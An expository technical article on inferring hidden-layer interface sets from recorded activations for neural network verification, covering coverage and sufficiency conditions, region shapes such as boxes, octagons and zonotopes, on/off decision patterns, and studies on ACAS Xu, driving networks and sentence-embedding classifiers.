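# Inferring hidden-layer interface sets for neural network verification from recorded activations

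## What a hidden-layer interface set is and what must be proved about it

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network behaves acceptably on every permitted input, not only on the inputs someone tested. The computation these proofs require grows quickly with the size of the network. One way to reduce it is to split the network at a hidden layer and prove something about each part separately. An interface set connects the two proofs. It is a set of possible values at that layer, chosen so that every permitted input produces a value in the set and every value in the set leads to an acceptable output.

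Finding such a set is the hard part, but an engineer can guess one from data with little effort. The engineer runs the network on sample inputs, records the values at the hidden layer, and either draws a region around them or looks for a pattern of neurons that are on and off. Whether the guess supports a proof depends on two conditions, and the data are much more informative about one than the other.

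### Networks, activations and verifiers

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result (Bollig, *Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes, 2026). In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron, and its output on a given input is its activation. A ReLU neuron is on when its activation is above zero and off when it is zero.

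A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a required output property, then proves the property for the whole region, finds a counterexample, or gives up. This is hard because each neuron can be on or off. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can settle the question quickly. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Real verifiers rule out most combinations early, but no known algorithm is fast on all verification problems. Bollig gives a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether some input meets one list of linear constraints while its output meets another.

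Verifiers often use approximations to reduce computation. An over-approximation contains the whole set and may include points outside it. An under-approximation contains only points in the set and may miss some of them. A method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds for all permitted inputs, including those that were never sampled. Methods usually become unsound by approximating in the wrong direction.

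### The two conditions

Choose a hidden layer, the cut layer, and write the network f as f(x) = h(g(x)). The first part g computes everything up to and including the cut layer, and h computes the rest. Let X be the set of permitted inputs and P the set of acceptable outputs. The goal is to show that f(x) lies in P for every x in X. An interface set S must meet two conditions:

- Coverage: g(X) ⊆ S. Every permitted input produces a cut-layer vector inside S.
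- Sufficiency: h(S) ⊆ P. Every vector in S leads to an acceptable output.

Coverage and sufficiency together imply that f(x) is in P for every x in X. By coverage, g(x) is in S, so by sufficiency h(g(x)) is in P, and h(g(x)) is f(x).

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule with an on/off pattern as S: if the input condition implies the pattern, and the pattern implies the output condition, then the input condition implies the output condition. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) states the rule for sets in general. It starts with the extreme case where S contains every vector of the right length. Coverage then holds automatically, but the paper calls this choice overly conservative because sufficiency must hold even for vectors that no input can produce.

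Enlarging S makes coverage more likely to hold and sufficiency less likely, and shrinking it does the reverse. A failure of either condition rules out this S but leaves the property itself undecided. If a verifier finds a vector in S that leads to a bad output, perhaps no permitted input produces that vector, in which case the network is fine and S is too big. Likewise, an input whose hidden-layer vector falls outside S may still get a good output.

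Logicians call an object of this kind a Craig interpolant. Given two statements that contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a third statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. Here the first statement is "z is the cut-layer vector of a permitted input", the second is "z leads to an unacceptable output", and they share only z. Gopinath and colleagues accordingly describe their patterns as interpolants. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) surveys how interpolation is used to infer loop invariants and compute abstractions of ordinary programs. Those techniques derive the interpolant by reasoning about the program, whereas a set inferred from activations starts as a guess.

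### A running example

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases:

- Layer 1: a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- Layer 2: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- Outputs: y1 = c − d, y2 = d − c

The two outputs are scores for two classes, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. For the verification problem, we restrict the inputs to a permitted region that is not in the paper, with x1 between 1 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 0.4. The property to prove is y1 > y2, which is equivalent to c > d.

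At the four corners of the region the network computes these values:

| Input (x1, x2) | Layer 1 (a, b) | Layer 2 (c, d) | Outputs (y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (2, −1) | (3, 1) | (1.3, 0) | (1.3, −1.3) |
| (1, 0.4) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.02, 0) | (0.02, −0.02) |
| (2, 0.4) | (1.6, 2.4) | (0.32, 0) | (0.32, −0.32) |

Four inputs are enough to prove the property for this whole region, though they normally would not be, because x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 never go below zero here. The first layer is therefore linear on the region, and so are the quantities that enter c and d. A linear quantity on a rectangle takes its extremes at the corners, so 0.5a − 0.2b is never below 0.02 and −0.5a + 0.1b is always negative. This means that c is at least 0.02 and d is zero throughout the region, so the property is true, although by a narrow margin at the input (1, 0.4).

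### Which sets would do

Write h⁻¹(P) for the set of all cut-layer vectors that h maps to acceptable outputs. Sufficiency then says S ⊆ h⁻¹(P), and the two conditions join into one line:

g(X) ⊆ S ⊆ h⁻¹(P)

A valid interface set S satisfies g(X) ⊆ S ⊆ h⁻¹(P). Such a set exists exactly when the property holds. If S exists, then g(X) ⊆ h⁻¹(P), which is the property itself. Conversely, if the property holds, S = g(X) is valid.

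For a real network, both ends of the range can be unions of an enormous number of polyhedra, and writing either one down exactly can be as hard as verifying the network directly. (Some methods start from the right-hand end and compute a set backwards from the output property, without any data.) A useful S has to be simple, such as a box, a few linear inequalities or an on/off pattern, and a simple set may not exist between the two ends.

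The example, cut at layer 1, shows how this goes wrong. The value c is positive exactly when 0.5a exceeds 0.2b, that is, when b < 2.5a. In that case d is zero and the property holds. If b ≥ 2.5a, c is zero and the property fails. So for non-negative a and b, h⁻¹(P) is the wedge under the line b = 2.5a. The other end of the range, g(X), is the parallelogram whose corners are listed in the layer 1 column of the table. It fits under the line, but at the corner (0.6, 1.4) the line is only 0.1 higher.

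A box gives each neuron its own interval. Any box that covers the parallelogram must include all values of a from 0.6 to 3 and of b from 0 to 2.4. It therefore contains the point (0.6, 2.4), where c and d are both zero and the two scores tie, so no box at layer 1 can prove the property, even though it is true. On/off patterns at layer 1 also fail. Neuron a is on for every permitted input, but b is off at (1, −1) and on almost everywhere else, so a pattern that covers every permitted input cannot constrain b. The only constraint left is "a on", which admits the same bad point. A set with one slanted side does work. The set with a ≥ 0.6 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 2.4a contains all four corners, hence the whole parallelogram, and stays under the line.

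Cutting at layer 2 makes sufficiency easy to prove. The pattern "c on, d off", which Gopinath and colleagues use as an example of a layer property, is sufficient because y1 = c is then positive and y2 = −c negative. The corner calculation showed that the pattern also covers the region, but that calculation was the entire original problem. Moving the cut towards the output makes sufficiency easier to prove but means that proving coverage involves nearly the whole network, and moving it towards the input does the opposite.

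### What splitting saves

The first benefit is shorter solver time. In the worst-case count above, cutting a network of 300 ReLU neurons in the middle replaces one problem of 2³⁰⁰ combinations with two problems of 2¹⁵⁰ each. The actual reduction is much smaller, because verifiers never come near the worst case on problems they can solve.

Gopinath and colleagues tested an interface set on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. They used one of the 45 networks in a version of the system, with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. The property requires the advice to be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is at a range of 36,000 to 60,760 and its bearing, heading and speed, as well as the drone's own speed, are within stated intervals. The verifier Reluplex takes about 31 minutes to prove this on the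 whole network. They learned a pattern at layer 5 from data, and it held on all 195 training inputs that fell in the region and received that advice. They could prove sufficiency only after strengthening the pattern to constrain 48 of the 50 neurons, and that proof took 5 minutes. Proving coverage for the strengthened pattern took another 2 minutes.

Cutting the time from 31 minutes to seven is a real gain, though the seven minutes exclude the time spent learning the pattern, which averaged 45 seconds a layer. Results were less favourable on two other ACAS Xu properties, where no single pattern covered even all the training inputs in the region and the proofs needed a more elaborate scheme.

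The second reason to split the proof is memory. Some verifiers output a proof that a separate program can check, which requires storing many intermediate lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes these proofs as extremely large, which adds to the verifier's memory use, and reports that deleting unneeded lemmas shrank them by 37 to 82 percent on average. Splitting should also reduce memory use, because the verifier can finish one part, clear its working memory and begin the other, keeping only the description of S. This is an inference from the form of the argument, since the ACAS Xu experiment reported proof times but no memory figures.

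The third is reuse, which is possible because sufficiency does not depend on X. A proof that S leads only to acceptable outputs also applies to any other input region with the same output property, so only coverage needs a new proof. In the ACAS Xu study, the search picked the same layer 5 pattern for all three properties.

Despite these gains, cutting the network loses information. The second proof can use only the fact that the vector is somewhere in S, so a true property can become unprovable, as it did with the box.

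### Why recordings approach from inside

Running the network on a finite sample of permitted inputs and recording the cut-layer vectors gives an under-approximation of g(X), since every recorded vector belongs to g(X). Larger samples capture more of g(X), but coverage requires S to contain all of it, and a finite list of its members is not enough to determine its boundary. A set drawn around the recordings contains more than the recorded vectors, but its boundary still depends on which inputs were sampled.

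In the running example, suppose the sample consists of the inputs (1, −1), (2, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The recorded pairs (a, b) are (2, 0), (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the smallest box around them has a between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2. This box is sufficient because b stays below 2.5a even at the worst corner, (1, 2). A verifier will confirm this, but that does not prove the property for every permitted input, because the permitted input (1, 0.4) produces (0.6, 1.4), which is outside the box. The box also contains points that no permitted input produces, such as (1, 2).

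The box never meets both conditions, however much data is collected. As the sample fills the region, the box grows towards the full box, and before it gets there it includes points above the line and is no longer sufficient. With the slanted shape, enough data could produce a valid set, although the data alone could not show that the set was valid. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a set they build from training data may under-approximate what the network can produce.

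### Guess and check in ordinary software

This problem arose in proofs about programs long before anyone verified neural networks, because those proofs depend on invariants, which programmers seldom write down. An invariant is a statement that is true every time a program reaches a certain point, such as "this index is never below −1".

Daikon, a tool that Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) present in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, guesses likely invariants from program runs. It records the values of variables while the program executes, tests 75 kinds of statement against them and reports the statements that held every time, after filtering out those that could easily be coincidence. One kind is "x lies between these two numbers", and a box around recorded activations bounds each neuron in the same way. In the tool's standard demonstration, on a small stack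 program, Daikon reports that no element of the stack is ever null because the test suite never pushed a null element, although the program allows them. Since Daikon's output carries no guarantee, Ernst and colleagues suggest passing it to a static checker, which reasons about the code without running it. In their experiments with the checker ESC/Java, over 95 percent of the reported properties were provable. That rate is encouraging, but it comes from Java programs and is little evidence of how many guesses would be provable at a hidden layer.

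*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that generates many candidate statements from the program text, without running the program. The tool has ESC/Java try to refute the candidates, deletes the refuted ones and repeats, because a deletion can undermine other candidates. The process stops at the unique largest subset of the candidates that ESC/Java cannot refute. On a 2,000-line program, the number of warnings fell from 252 to 41. In terms of interface sets, the loop checks coverage but not sufficiency, so the surviving statements can still be too weak to prove what the user wants.

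In *ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014), a learner proposes an invariant from a finite set of examples, and a teacher with access to the program and a constraint solver either accepts it or returns a reason for rejecting it. *ICE-DT* (Neider, Garg and Madhusudan, 2015) states the requirements in terms of sets: the invariant must contain all starting states, contain no bad states, and be closed under the program's steps. The first two match coverage and sufficiency. Closure is required because a loop returns to the same point repeatedly. This requirement creates the problem that ICE was built to solve: when a step leads from a state inside the proposed set to one outside it, the teacher cannot tell whether to add the second state or remove the first.

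A feed-forward network applies each layer only once, so S needs no closure condition and that dilemma never arises. If x is a permitted input and g(x) is outside S, every valid S must contain g(x). If a vector in S leads to a bad output, no valid S may contain it. If g(x) is also such a vector, x is a genuine counterexample and the search ends. Networks are the easier case in this respect. The difficulties are the size of each check and whether anyone can write down X for the checker to use.

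### Three kinds of permitted input

Sometimes X is a formally stated region. For example, the ACAS Xu property above gives an interval for each measured quantity. Another common region is the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. In these cases, coverage is an exact mathematical statement that a verifier can try to prove.

For a camera network, the whole input box, in which every pixel takes any value between 0 and 1, is always available as a formal input set. A proof over this box would be sound because it contains every realistic image. But the box is nearly useless in practice because it also contains vastly more visual noise, which nobody trained the network to handle. Cheng and colleagues, who worked on a network from Audi that computes where a car should drive next, report that verification from this starting point always ends in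 counterexamples, and that experts reject them because the images (some without any texture) are so far from anything a camera would see.

People usually want a proof about realistic images, for instance all images in which the road bends strongly to the right, but no formula defines that set. Bollig similarly notes that anyone who could write down a definition of pictures of dogs would probably not need the neural network. One response is to use a second trained network in place of the missing definition. Cheng and colleagues attach a classifier to the cut layer that decides whether the road bends right. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) generalises the idea to "specification networks" and recommends training them on different data from the network under test, to avoid systematic errors. A proof obtained this way covers the images the classifier accepts, so it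 applies to roads that bend right only as far as the classifier is correct.

For realistic images, a verifier can still prove sufficiency, because S, h and P are explicit mathematical objects. Coverage depends on X, so it cannot be formally stated or proved when X has no definition. In that case, Cheng and colleagues accept the proof conditionally and use a runtime monitor to check whether each image's cut-layer vector falls inside S.

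## Building a region around recorded activations

To guess an interface set from data, an engineer picks a cut layer, runs the network on a sample of inputs, records the cut-layer vector for each input, and fits a shape around the vectors. The result, called a sampled set, contains every recorded vector, and its other members depend on the shape. Tight shapes make sufficiency easier to prove, but they take more computation to build and test, and some verifiers do not support them.

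### Choosing and recording the sample

The training data is the obvious sample because the engineer already has it. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues took images from one segment of the German A9 highway, in varying weather and lanes, so their region describes driving on that road. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) build regions to detect when an image classifier is given an object from a class absent from its training data. They keep a separate sample for each class and leave out misclassified images because this improved detection.

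Dropping permitted inputs with unacceptable outputs from the sample is dangerous for a proof, because it hides counterexamples to the property. The verifier may then prove sufficiency for the smaller region, but coverage is false because the region excludes the activations of those inputs.

Recording takes one run of the network per input. To build a box, a program needs to store only the smallest and largest value seen so far for each neuron. It can discard each activation vector after reading it, so memory use does not grow with the number of inputs. Some of the other shapes below need extra running bounds, and others need the vectors themselves.

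### Boxes

Suppose the cut layer has d neurons and the engineer has recorded N vectors. Write mᵢ and Mᵢ for the smallest and largest recorded value of neuron i. The box is

S = { z : mᵢ − δ ≤ zᵢ ≤ Mᵢ + δ for every neuron i }

where δ is a small margin, possibly zero. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give this formula along with the question that goes to the verifier: does the box contain a vector z for which h(z) is unsafe? If the answer is no, sufficiency holds. Building the box takes a number of steps proportional to dN, testing a vector takes 2d comparisons, and every verifier accepts a box as input. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, list storage, construction, membership tests and control over coarseness as the costs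 that matter, and chose boxes over more elaborate shapes after a preliminary study.

In a new sample for the running example, cut at layer 1, the inputs (1, 0), (2, −1), (1.5, 0.2) and (1, −1) produce the pairs (a, b) = (1, 1), (3, 1), (1.3, 1.7) and (2, 0). The box around these pairs has a between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 1.7. The property holds wherever b < 2.5a, so it is enough to check the corner with the smallest a and the largest b. At that corner, (1, 1.7), the limit on b is 2.5, and the network computes c = 0.16 and d = 0. The box is therefore sufficient, but this check does not show whether it covers the permitted region.

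The box can be enlarged slightly and still be sufficient. With a margin of 0.2, the worst corner moves to (0.8, 1.9), where the limit is 2, so sufficiency holds. With a margin of 0.25, it moves to (0.75, 1.95), where the limit is 1.875, so sufficiency fails. Henzinger and colleagues also enlarged their boxes, by 10 percent, for a set of German traffic signs, because they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize.

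As shown earlier, the tightest box that holds every reachable vector fails at its corner (0.6, 2.4). The only input that produces this vector is (1.5, 0.9), which is outside the permitted region because that region stops at x2 = 0.4. The box still includes the corner because it bounds a and b separately, so it can't exclude the combination of a small a and a large b, which never occurs.

### Bounds on differences

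One remedy is to record how far apart two neurons can be and add those limits to the box:

lᵢⱼ ≤ zᵢ − zⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ for chosen pairs i, j

In the example, b − a equals 2x2, which is at most 0.8 in the permitted region. Adding b − a ≤ 0.8 to the failed box restores the proof. Since b is at most a + 0.8 and a is at least 0.6, 0.5a − 0.2b is at least 0.3a − 0.16, which is at least 0.02. Similarly, −0.5a + 0.1b is at most −0.4a + 0.08, which is negative. So c is positive and d is zero everywhere in the set.

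The number 0.8 comes from knowing the permitted region. In the four recorded pairs, b − a is 0, −2, 0.4 and −2, so an upper limit based on the data alone would be 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues added difference bounds for neighbouring neurons in the Audi network, where plain intervals were often too coarse. A layer of d neurons has only d − 1 neighbouring pairs, so the number of difference bounds grows linearly with d. However, the order of neurons in an ordinary fully connected layer is arbitrary, so two neurons that rise and fall together may be far apart. The toy network avoids this problem only because its layers have two neurons each.

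Bounding the sum and the difference of every pair gives a shape called an octagon. In the example, a + b equals 2x1 and b − a equals 2x2, so an octagon with the right bounds matches the reachable parallelogram exactly. Storage and the time for a membership test grow with d². On the MNIST handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues needed 121 seconds with octagons at one layer and 2 seconds with boxes at four layers, and the boxes detected more unfamiliar digits with fewer false warnings. This is good evidence for using boxes in detection but weaker evidence about proofs, because the experiment compared different numbers of layers and did not test whether a verifier could prove anything over either shape.

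Difference and sum bounds are linear inequalities, which many exact verifiers can accept directly. Cheng and colleagues translated their whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables for the neurons' states.

### Rotated boxes and zonotopes

A box can also fit a slanted cloud of vectors if the engineer rotates the axes first. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, choose the rotation with a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of the recorded vectors, and then draw an ordinary box in the new coordinates. Any verifier can handle this box, because multiplying the rotation into the first weight matrix of h gives an equivalent network that takes rotated vectors as input.

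How much rotating the box helps depends on the sample. In the running example, a rotation of 45 degrees would allow a perfect fit. The decomposition of the four recorded pairs instead gives a rotation of about 24 degrees, which shrinks the box's area only from 3.4 to 3.34.

A zonotope is more flexible. It consists of a centre c and a list of direction vectors g₁, …, gₚ, and contains every point

z = c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ with each λᵢ between −1 and 1

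Building a zonotope takes on the order of dp steps, and testing whether a point lies in it requires solving a linear program for the λ values. Casadio and colleagues report that most state-of-the-art verifiers do not support zonotopes. This seems to be a practical limitation rather than a mathematical one, because the λ values form a box. A linear layer placed in front of h could map them to z, so the verifier would only have to handle a box query.

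### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains the recorded vectors. It consists of all their weighted averages:

S = { λ₁v₁ + … + λ_N v_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ add up to 1 }

Computing the sides of the hull of N vectors with d coordinates takes on the order of N^(d/2) steps. One dataset in the study by Casadio and colleagues has 3,400 vectors with 30 coordinates, which would take about 10⁵³ steps, so they rule out the hull.

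A linear program can test membership without the sides by checking whether any weights λ satisfy the definition for a given z. The program has N unknowns and d + 1 equations. A verifier that accepts linear constraints can also treat the weights as additional variables. This is trivial with seven recorded vectors, but using the 60,000 training images of MNIST adds 60,000 variables to a problem that is already hard.

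The hull is also useful for diagnosis, because every convex set that contains the recorded vectors contains their hull. If the verifier finds a bad vector in the hull, no box, octagon or zonotope around the same sample can be sufficient, and the engineer has to split the sample or move the cut. The hull's tightness is a disadvantage for coverage, since a new vector just beyond the recorded ones falls outside it.

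### Boxes around clusters

If the recorded vectors form separate groups, any single convex shape that contains them also includes the space between the groups. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by running k-means clustering on the vectors of each class and drawing one box per cluster. K-means requires the number of clusters in advance, so they increase it until the improvement in fit drops below a chosen threshold. On MNIST, the clustering took 159 seconds on average and drawing the boxes took less than 8 seconds.

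The interface set is then the union of the boxes, which is sufficient exactly when every box is sufficient. A verifier can therefore check the boxes one at a time or in parallel, and any failure can be traced to a particular cluster.

In the example, the best division into two clusters pairs (1, 1) with (1.3, 1.7) and (3, 1) with (2, 0). Both boxes are sufficient, and together they cover an area of 1.21, about a third of the single box's area. However, the permitted input (1.5, 0) produces (1.5, 1.5), which lies inside the hull of the four pairs but in neither box. Clustering cannot distinguish a region that no permitted input reaches from one that the four sampled inputs happened to miss.

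The table compares the main shapes. The computation figures give only orders of magnitude, and the last column gives the area of each shape around the four recorded pairs.

| Shape | Building | Testing one vector | Input to a verifier | Area in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | dN | d | Accepted by all | 3.4 |
| Box with neighbour differences | dN | d | Linear inequalities | 2.86 |
| Octagon | d²N | d² | Linear inequalities | 2.11 |
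| Convex hull | N^(d/2) for the sides; nothing if kept as a list | Linear program with N unknowns | One extra variable per recorded vector | 1.7 |
| k clustered boxes | Clustering, then dN | kd | k separate box queries | 1.21 |

The reachable parallelogram has an area of 2.8, so the octagon, the hull and the clustered boxes are all too small to contain it.

### Moving the cut layer

Splitting the network at a different layer can help more than changing the region's shape. In the example, no box works at layer 1, but the tightest box at layer 2 does, because c ranges from 0.02 to 1.3 there and d is always zero. Layer 2 has already computed the weighted difference 0.5a − 0.2b, the slanted direction that a box at layer 1 could not express.

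If only a linear function remains after the cut, sufficiency does not even require a verifier. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use this for guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content on behalf of a language model. They cut at the last hidden vector z, where the classifier computes a weighted sum w·z + β and passes it through the sigmoid, an increasing function that produces a score between 0 and 1. Over a box with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, the smallest possible sum is

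Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + β

If the score at this smallest sum is above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box. The calculation is exact and takes on the order of d steps.

The same formula works in the running example. At layer 2, the four sampled inputs give c between 0.3 and 1.3 and d = 0. The difference between the scores is y1 − y2 = 2c − 2d. Its smallest value over the sampled box is 0.6, so the box is sufficient.

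Late layers are also convenient because they tend to be narrow. The last hidden layers of the two networks that Henzinger and colleagues tested have 40 and 84 neurons, whereas a camera network can have millions in total. Henzinger and colleagues also assume that inputs of the same class produce similar vectors near the output, which keeps the region around each class small.

Besides making coverage harder to prove, a late cut can make it harder to train the classifier that stands in for a definition of the input. Cheng and colleagues could not train this classifier for some properties. When they tried to recognise from late layers whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information its output does not need. A property that depends on such information may require an earlier cut, with more neurons to bound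 and more layers for the verifier to analyse.

### Regions around sentence embeddings

The cut layer is easy to choose for text, because a sentence is a string of separate symbols and has no natural neighbourhood like the slightly brighter and darker versions of an image. In a 2025 journal article, Casadio and colleagues therefore cut the system at the sentence embedding, the vector that a language model computes to represent a sentence. This language model, called the encoder, is the first part g. The verifier analyses only the second part h, a small classifier with 30 inputs, a layer of 128 neurons and two outputs.

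The researchers used two datasets. The first has 6,800 sentences, and the classifier must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The second has 2,917 queries, and the classifier must recognise medical questions so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The researchers drew rotated boxes in the embedding space in several ways. They measured the share of boxes for which a verifier could prove that the classifier gives the intended answer everywhere in the box, and the share of new sentences whose embeddings fell inside some box. They generated the new sentences by altering the training sentences, for instance by adding typing errors, dropping words or changing tenses.

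These are the results with ERAN, a verifier that uses approximations and can give up on true properties:

| Region | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box around the whole class, shrunk to exclude the other class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| A cube around each sentence, half-width 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
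| A cube around each sentence, half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| A box around each sentence and its altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The verifier can prove almost all of the small cubes, but this high proof rate means little because the cubes contain almost nothing except the sentences at their centres. Clustering did not solve the problem either, because with 50 to 250 clusters per class, the verifier could prove at most about 4 percent of the boxes.

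In the last row, the altered versions are word-level changes for the robot questions and machine-written variants for the medical queries. These boxes have volumes broadly comparable to the larger cubes, yet more of them pass verification and they contain slightly more new sentences. This suggests that aligning boxes with the direction in which real sentences vary helps independently of size. The containment figures call for some caution because they include boxes that failed verification, and because the test sentences were derived from the same training sentences as the boxes, partly by the same kinds of alteration.

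The choice of verifier also changed the results. Marabou, an exact verifier built on the Reluplex algorithm, proved 11.7 percent of the boxes around robot questions and 61.6 percent of those around medical queries. Casadio and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the worst vectors they could find inside the boxes, which changes h to suit S rather than S to suit h. The best proof rates rose to 46 percent for robot questions and 83 percent for medical queries, and a third verifier, αβ-CROWN, reached 88 percent on one set of medical boxes. The verifier CORA proved 29 percent of those same boxes but 56 percent when it used zonotopes, so a better shape can make up for some of a verifier's imprecision.

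A proof over a box guarantees that the classifier gives every vector in it the same answer, but that answer may be wrong for some sentences whose embeddings fall inside. Casadio and colleagues call it an embedding error when a verified box contains a sentence of the wrong class, and they searched for such errors by embedding altered versions of sentences from the other class. In the worst case, three boxes around robot questions contained such a sentence. For example, the classifier provably treats "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?", as a question about being a machine. The search found no embedding errors among the medical queries.

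The reported error rate is 0.09 percent, or three out of 3,400 boxes. But only about 744 of those boxes had passed verification, and three out of 744 is 0.4 percent. That is still low, although the test can find only errors that its own altered sentences expose.

Some of the errors may already be in the sample before the boxes are built. The researchers had a chatbot rephrase sentences to get more examples for the boxes, and asked two people to check 50 of the rephrased robot questions. One judged that 20 percent no longer belonged to the original class, and the other judged that 24 percent didn't. They often disagreed about which ones, partly because it is unclear what counts as asking about a machine. Removing rephrasings whose embeddings were far from the original's raised the proof rate in the main experiment from 16 to 22 percent, but the number of boxes with errors rose from one to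 three.

Whether these errors matter depends on what the classifier is for. If it sends risky questions to a scripted answer, catching an insult by mistake is acceptable. If the verified boxes were meant to contain only safe requests, the same error would let through a dangerous request that had been verified as safe.

Kezins and colleagues applied rotated boxes to much larger encoders. They trained toxicity classifiers on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the last hidden vectors of 10,000 harmful texts, and checked single and clustered boxes with the formula given earlier. Every configuration failed because the region always contained a vector that the classifier would classify as non-toxic.

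The paper calls these vectors safety holes, which is stronger than the result supports. It has no way to turn the vectors back into text, so it is unknown whether any prompt produces them. One of its two thresholds balances missed harmful texts against false alarms, so some boxes may have failed simply because the classifier missed a recorded text. Any box that contains the vector of a missed text must fail. The boxes also failed at the other, more cautious threshold, which was set low enough to catch every harmful text in the evaluation set.

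For Llama, the single box also contained only 23 percent of the held-out harmful texts, so it failed to cover the inputs it was meant to describe even though it was already too large to be sufficient.

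## Learning on/off patterns that predict an output

The regions in the previous section come from recorded activations alone. Gopinath and colleagues also use the outputs. They record which neurons are on and whether the output has the required property, then look for a small group of neurons whose on/off states predict the property. The resulting pattern does not constrain the other neurons, so it can contain vectors far from any recorded one. That helps with coverage but raises the chance that some vector in the set leads to an output without the property.

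### Decision patterns and support

A decision pattern σ names some neurons that must be on and some that must be off. Write N(x) for the output of neuron N on input x. The input satisfies the pattern when

N(x) > 0 for every neuron N that σ marks on, and N(x) = 0 for every neuron N that σ marks off

The pattern guarantees an output property P if every input that satisfies it has an acceptable output:

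for all x: σ(x) ⇒ f(x) ∈ P

This condition is slightly weaker than sufficiency, because it concerns only hidden-layer vectors that some input can produce.

A pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its neurons breaks the guarantee. In the running example, "c on, d off" guarantees y1 > y2 but is not minimal, because "c on" is enough. When c is on, 0.5a exceeds 0.2b, so −0.5a + 0.1b is negative and d is off.

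The support of a pattern is the probability that an input satisfies it. The true distribution of inputs is rarely known, so Gopinath and colleagues instead count how many inputs in a dataset satisfy the pattern. For networks too large to verify, they suggest settling for a probabilistic guarantee that an input satisfying the pattern has an acceptable output with probability at least τ.

Layer properties and input properties differ in which neurons their patterns include. A layer property uses neurons from a single layer, so it defines an interface set at that layer. An input property uses a closed pattern, which includes every neuron that feeds into any neuron in the pattern, directly or through other layers.

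### Why closed patterns are convex

The inputs that satisfy a closed pattern are exactly the solutions of a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron in the pattern. The proof proceeds layer by layer.

A neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(w·x + b). It is on when w·x + b > 0 and off when w·x + b ≤ 0, and both conditions are linear inequalities on the input.

For a neuron N in a later layer, suppose the claim holds for all the neurons that feed it. The pattern fixes their states. The off neurons contribute zero to N, and the on neurons contribute a linear function of x, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The sum that enters N is therefore also a linear function of x, say W·x + B, where "linear" (here and above) allows for an added constant. Marking N on adds the inequality W·x + B > 0, and marking it off adds W·x + B ≤ 0. Repeating this step up to the last layer in the pattern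 completes the list.

Each inequality keeps one side of a flat boundary, so the set of solutions is convex: the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. In the running example, the input (1, 0.4) turns a, b and c on and d off, which gives four inequalities:

- a on: x1 − x2 > 0
- b on: x1 + x2 > 0
- c on: 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 > 0
- d off: −0.4x1 + 0.6x2 ≤ 0

This makes coverage easy to check without a verifier. Evaluating the four inequalities at the corners of the permitted region shows that they all hold everywhere except at (1, −1), where x1 + x2 is zero, so the pattern covers the rest of the region.

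A layer property is also convex in the space of values at its own layer, where it only requires some coordinates to be positive and others to be zero. In the input space, it is a union of up to 2ᵏ convex regions, where k is the number of neurons before the layer. The property doesn't constrain those earlier neurons, and each combination of their on/off states gives a different closed pattern.

The union need not be convex. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (−1, −1) both turn c off, but their midpoint (0, −0.25) turns it on. This is why a layer property can group many different-looking inputs, and why it is harder for a verifier to prove that a permitted region lies inside the union.

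### Relaxing the pattern of one input

Gopinath and colleagues construct input properties by starting from one input with an acceptable output and recording the state of every neuron. They then free as many neurons as they can:

1. Ask the verifier whether the full pattern guarantees P. If it does not, add P itself as a further constraint and stop. The network is linear on the pattern, so the result is still convex when P is.
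2. If the full pattern is enough, free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. Continue backwards, one layer at a time, until the guarantee fails, then restore the layer that caused the failure.
3. Within that layer, free the neurons one at a time, and restore any neuron that the guarantee needs.

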